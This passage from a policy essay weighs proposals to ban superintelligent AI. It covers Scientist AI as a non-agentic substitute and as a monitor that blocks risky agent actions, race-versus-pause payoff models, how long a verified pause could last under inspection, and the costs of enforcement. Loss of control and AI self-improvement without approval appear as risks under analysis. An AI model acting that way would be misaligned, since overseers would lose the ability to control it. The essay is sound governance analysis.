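Supporters of a ban still want many of the benefits that human-level machines could bring. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a substitute called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would have no goals in the world and take no actions. For the nurse with the doubtful alarm, it would estimate the chance that her patient was really failing, and she would decide what to do.

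Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI to check the actions of other machines. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and the system would block it if the probability was too high. The limit would have to be very strict for an agent that acts often. If the system allowed actions with up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, an agent that took a million actions a day could cause up to 100 harmful events a day on average.

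A question-answering machine like Scientist AI could help researchers find drugs, but it couldn't run a hospital ward at night. Someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and automatically carrying out the answer. A prohibition would still have to forbid that conversion, so Scientist AI is a good complement to a ban but not a substitute for one.

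A substitute that is good at science might also be illegal. Aguirre's line would allow it, because it lacks autonomy. But it would probably be good at AI research too, a trait the US bill forbids, and training it would probably take more than the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Legislators who want this substitute would need to write an exception for it.

### Would rivals build anyway?

The most common objection to a prohibition is that other countries would ignore it. Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, doubts that China would abide by such rules, and says a domestic ban would constrain America while companies like DeepSeek continued their work. This objection rests on the claim that each country does better by racing, whatever the other does.

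*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests that claim with a model of two states. Each can race towards superintelligence or pause to make development as safe as possible. A state that pauses can still win later. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its machine, which harms both states equally.

Suppose the states are evenly matched and the winner takes everything. Winning safely is worth 1, losing to a rival that keeps control is worth 0, and a loss of control costs each state *C*. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. With a moderate amount of uncertainty about the technology, a state that races against a paused rival raises its chance to 68%. Its expected payoffs are:

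- 0.5 if both pause;
- 0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*) if it races and its rival pauses;
- 0.32 − 0.68 × 0.15*C* if it pauses and its rival races;
- 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15*C* if both race.

| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race | Its best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.35 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.20 | Copy the rival |
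| 3 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.02 | −0.03 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

At a cost of 0.5, both states race and get 0.35 each, though each would get 0.50 if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma that critics of a ban usually assume the world is in. At a cost of 1.5, each state would pause if it trusted the other to pause, so inspections and diplomacy can determine whether they do. At a cost of 3, a state would pause even if its rival raced. The first case changes to the second at a cost of about 0.76, and the second to the third at about 2.16.

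Those thresholds are low. A cost of 2.16 means that the gap between losing to a rival and losing control is only about twice the gap between winning and losing to a rival. A government that took the death of all its citizens seriously would surely assign a higher cost. Sobel makes much the same point without the mathematics, arguing in PoliticsHome that a superintelligence would be as dangerous to the country that built it as to everyone else.

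However, a government also has to believe the 15% figure. Suppose its leaders think racing carries only a 1% risk but gives the same advantage in speed. They would race against a paused rival unless the cost were above 25, and they would pause against a racing one only if it were above 54. So the claim that rivals will build anyway is often a claim about how worried those rivals are. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have become more worried since 2023, citing an executive order by President Biden and a series of international summits, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Two of the seven researchers, including Aguirre, belong to the institute that published the Statement.

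In the model, a country that is ahead may do best to pause while its rival does best to race. If one state has a 73% chance of winning when both make the same choice, this happens at any cost between about 0.70 and 1.57, because the leader's pause gives the rival a chance to catch up. Promises to share the benefits make pausing more attractive. If the loser in an evenly matched race kept 30% of the value of winning, the two thresholds would fall from 0.76 and 2.16 to 0.23 and 1.22.

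Chinese opinion is less uniform than talk of a race suggests. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu, signed the Statement on Superintelligence. At a 2024 meeting in Beijing, Chinese and Western scientists agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Ding Xuexiang, a Chinese vice premier, was asking for better governance, not a halt, when he told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver can't confidently accelerate without working brakes. But Roussel and colleagues note that Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

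Sanders has brought American and Chinese scientists together at the Capitol to discuss the risks. Improve the News summarizes one side's complaint that this would let Beijing shape America's AI. But if mistrust is all that keeps each country from pausing, they need this kind of contact. Chinese support for slowing AI development makes an agreement possible, but is weak evidence that Beijing would sign one that stopped its own companies.

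### How long could a pause last?

A government that prefers restraint still needs to know it would discover cheating in time. Scher and colleagues think that is feasible, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few factories can make. Under their treaty, intelligence agencies would find existing chips through sales records, power use and whistleblowers, and authorities would move any large group of them into monitored buildings. Inspectors would need physical access, since devices that could report a chip's use remotely aren't yet reliable. Inspectors would also interview researchers. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work.

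Even good inspections have to keep up with the growth of computing power. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, imagines two countries that have both paused, one six months behind the other. He defines catch-up time as the months the follower would need, if it secretly resumed work, to reach the leader's frozen level of capability. The leader has that long to discover the cheating and respond.

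In Gan's example, a follower that is six months behind when the leader pauses takes 12 months to catch up. About 81% of its initial progress comes from copying the leader, and it has less left to copy as it gets closer. This helps explain why an American pause might give up less of the country's lead than it seems. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States could pause alone for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, but catching up could take longer if the company depends on American progress.

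However, the two countries' compute keeps doubling every six months, even though neither uses it to improve its models. A secret programme that starts later has more chips, so it can catch up faster. After 12 months of perfect compliance, catch-up time falls to 8.6 months, and after 24 months to 5.7. Observers would miss this decline if they looked only at the two countries' best models, which do not change.

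Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every case. In the example, each country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it secretly advances without being caught, and 1 in an open race. If the other country responds to a discovered cheat by racing, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of discovery reaches 32%, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5. But inspectors have to find the cheating within the catch-up time, so halving that time doubles the effort they need. The agreement gains each country 1.5 over an open race, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring.

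| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Would both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The agreement stops being worth the cost of monitoring after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could never begin. Committing both countries to the same amount of safety research would extend it to 25.5 months, because cooperation would become safer and so more valuable. Closer rivals have less time for an agreement. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would work at the baseline monitoring cost.

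Gan chose these payoffs as illustrations, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The direction of the result matters more, and it is unfavorable for a halt that may have to last for decades. Deterrence also works only on governments that weigh the payoffs this way. If the chance of discovery is 32%, a government that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three.

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards. In the model, if both countries stopped the growth of compute this way, one that cheated late would have few more chips than one that cheated early. But a halt would also limit what people could do with the AI they already have.

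Each country's threat to answer cheating by racing also has to be believable, which is a problem if the danger is very high. With the estimate in Gan's scenario, an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, the leading country would rather wait than restart, even after catching its rival cheating. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research. So the fear that makes restraint attractive in Roussel's model can make it harder to deter a rival that is less afraid.

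### The case against any ban

Some opponents think the law can already deal with AI. Raus would prosecute fraud, hacking and theft by AI systems under existing laws, add narrow rules where those fall short, and give businesses the latest models so they can defend themselves. This would work for most of the harm AI does now, but less well for errors that nobody can undo, because prosecution comes after the event.

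In May 2025 Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that a treaty would track, called American limits on chip exports to China a failure. He said that the limits had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. If China made enough of its own chips, inspectors could no longer rely on the small number of suppliers that makes tracking feasible. A treaty that included China would at least give it less reason to build a separate supply.

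The Trump administration objects to the whole approach. It describes AI as a race that the United States has to win, and it told the United Nations in 2025 that it rejected centralised international control of AI. In the payoff table, a government behaves this way if it values winning highly and thinks a loss of control is unlikely. Evidence of danger might change the administration's position, but better inspections wouldn't.

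Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally in *AI as Normal Technology* that the knowledge needed to build powerful models is already widespread and the price of using it keeps falling, so governments could stop its spread only with increasingly harsh controls. They add that if those controls worked and only a few organisations had powerful models, a single failure or theft could do more damage, and fewer people could develop defences. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm from AI whoever causes it, for example by strengthening computer security and reporting incidents.

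The great advantage of resilience is that it would still help if somebody broke a ban. But Scher and colleagues argue that attack is sometimes much cheaper than defence, as with biological weapons, and that attackers may strike before the defences are ready. Mirror bacteria could be another example. Whether resilience is enough therefore depends on how capable the machines become. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that they will become superintelligent in any meaningful sense. If they are right, a ban would impose large burdens to prevent something that wasn't going to happen.

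### What enforcement would cost

The treaty's drafters admit that it would involve inspectors in data centres, surveillance of researchers and some risk of authoritarian abuse. Under the British draft, inspectors could enter business premises and test a company's AI systems without letting the company watch. The Home Secretary could add to the list of restricted skills, with Parliament's approval.

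Blaze Media's *Bern notice* warns that the American bill would let one cabinet department decide which advanced systems may proceed, and that the department could become politicised. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous for freedom, because one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. That is a good answer for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone else would be accepting new surveillance to prevent a concentration of power that may never occur. Courts and legislatures could limit the department's powers but would have little influence over a council in which Washington and Beijing each hold a veto.

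Enforcement could also lead to war. The treaty's members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions against a country that openly built superintelligence, but they could escalate to other ways of disrupting the work. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence outside the treaty about as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. If the country breaking the rules had nuclear weapons, an attack on its data centres might start such an exchange. This is a strong reason to bring every nuclear power into the agreement before anyone relies on force to uphold it.

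People would also lose benefits during a prohibition. Scher and colleagues call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. The rate given earlier, which counts only people now alive, is 16 months of delay for each percentage point of risk removed, so removing a 10% risk would justify a delay of about 13 years. Justifying a halt of several decades requires a higher estimate of the danger, lower hopes for what superintelligence could cure, or some concern for people who haven't been born.
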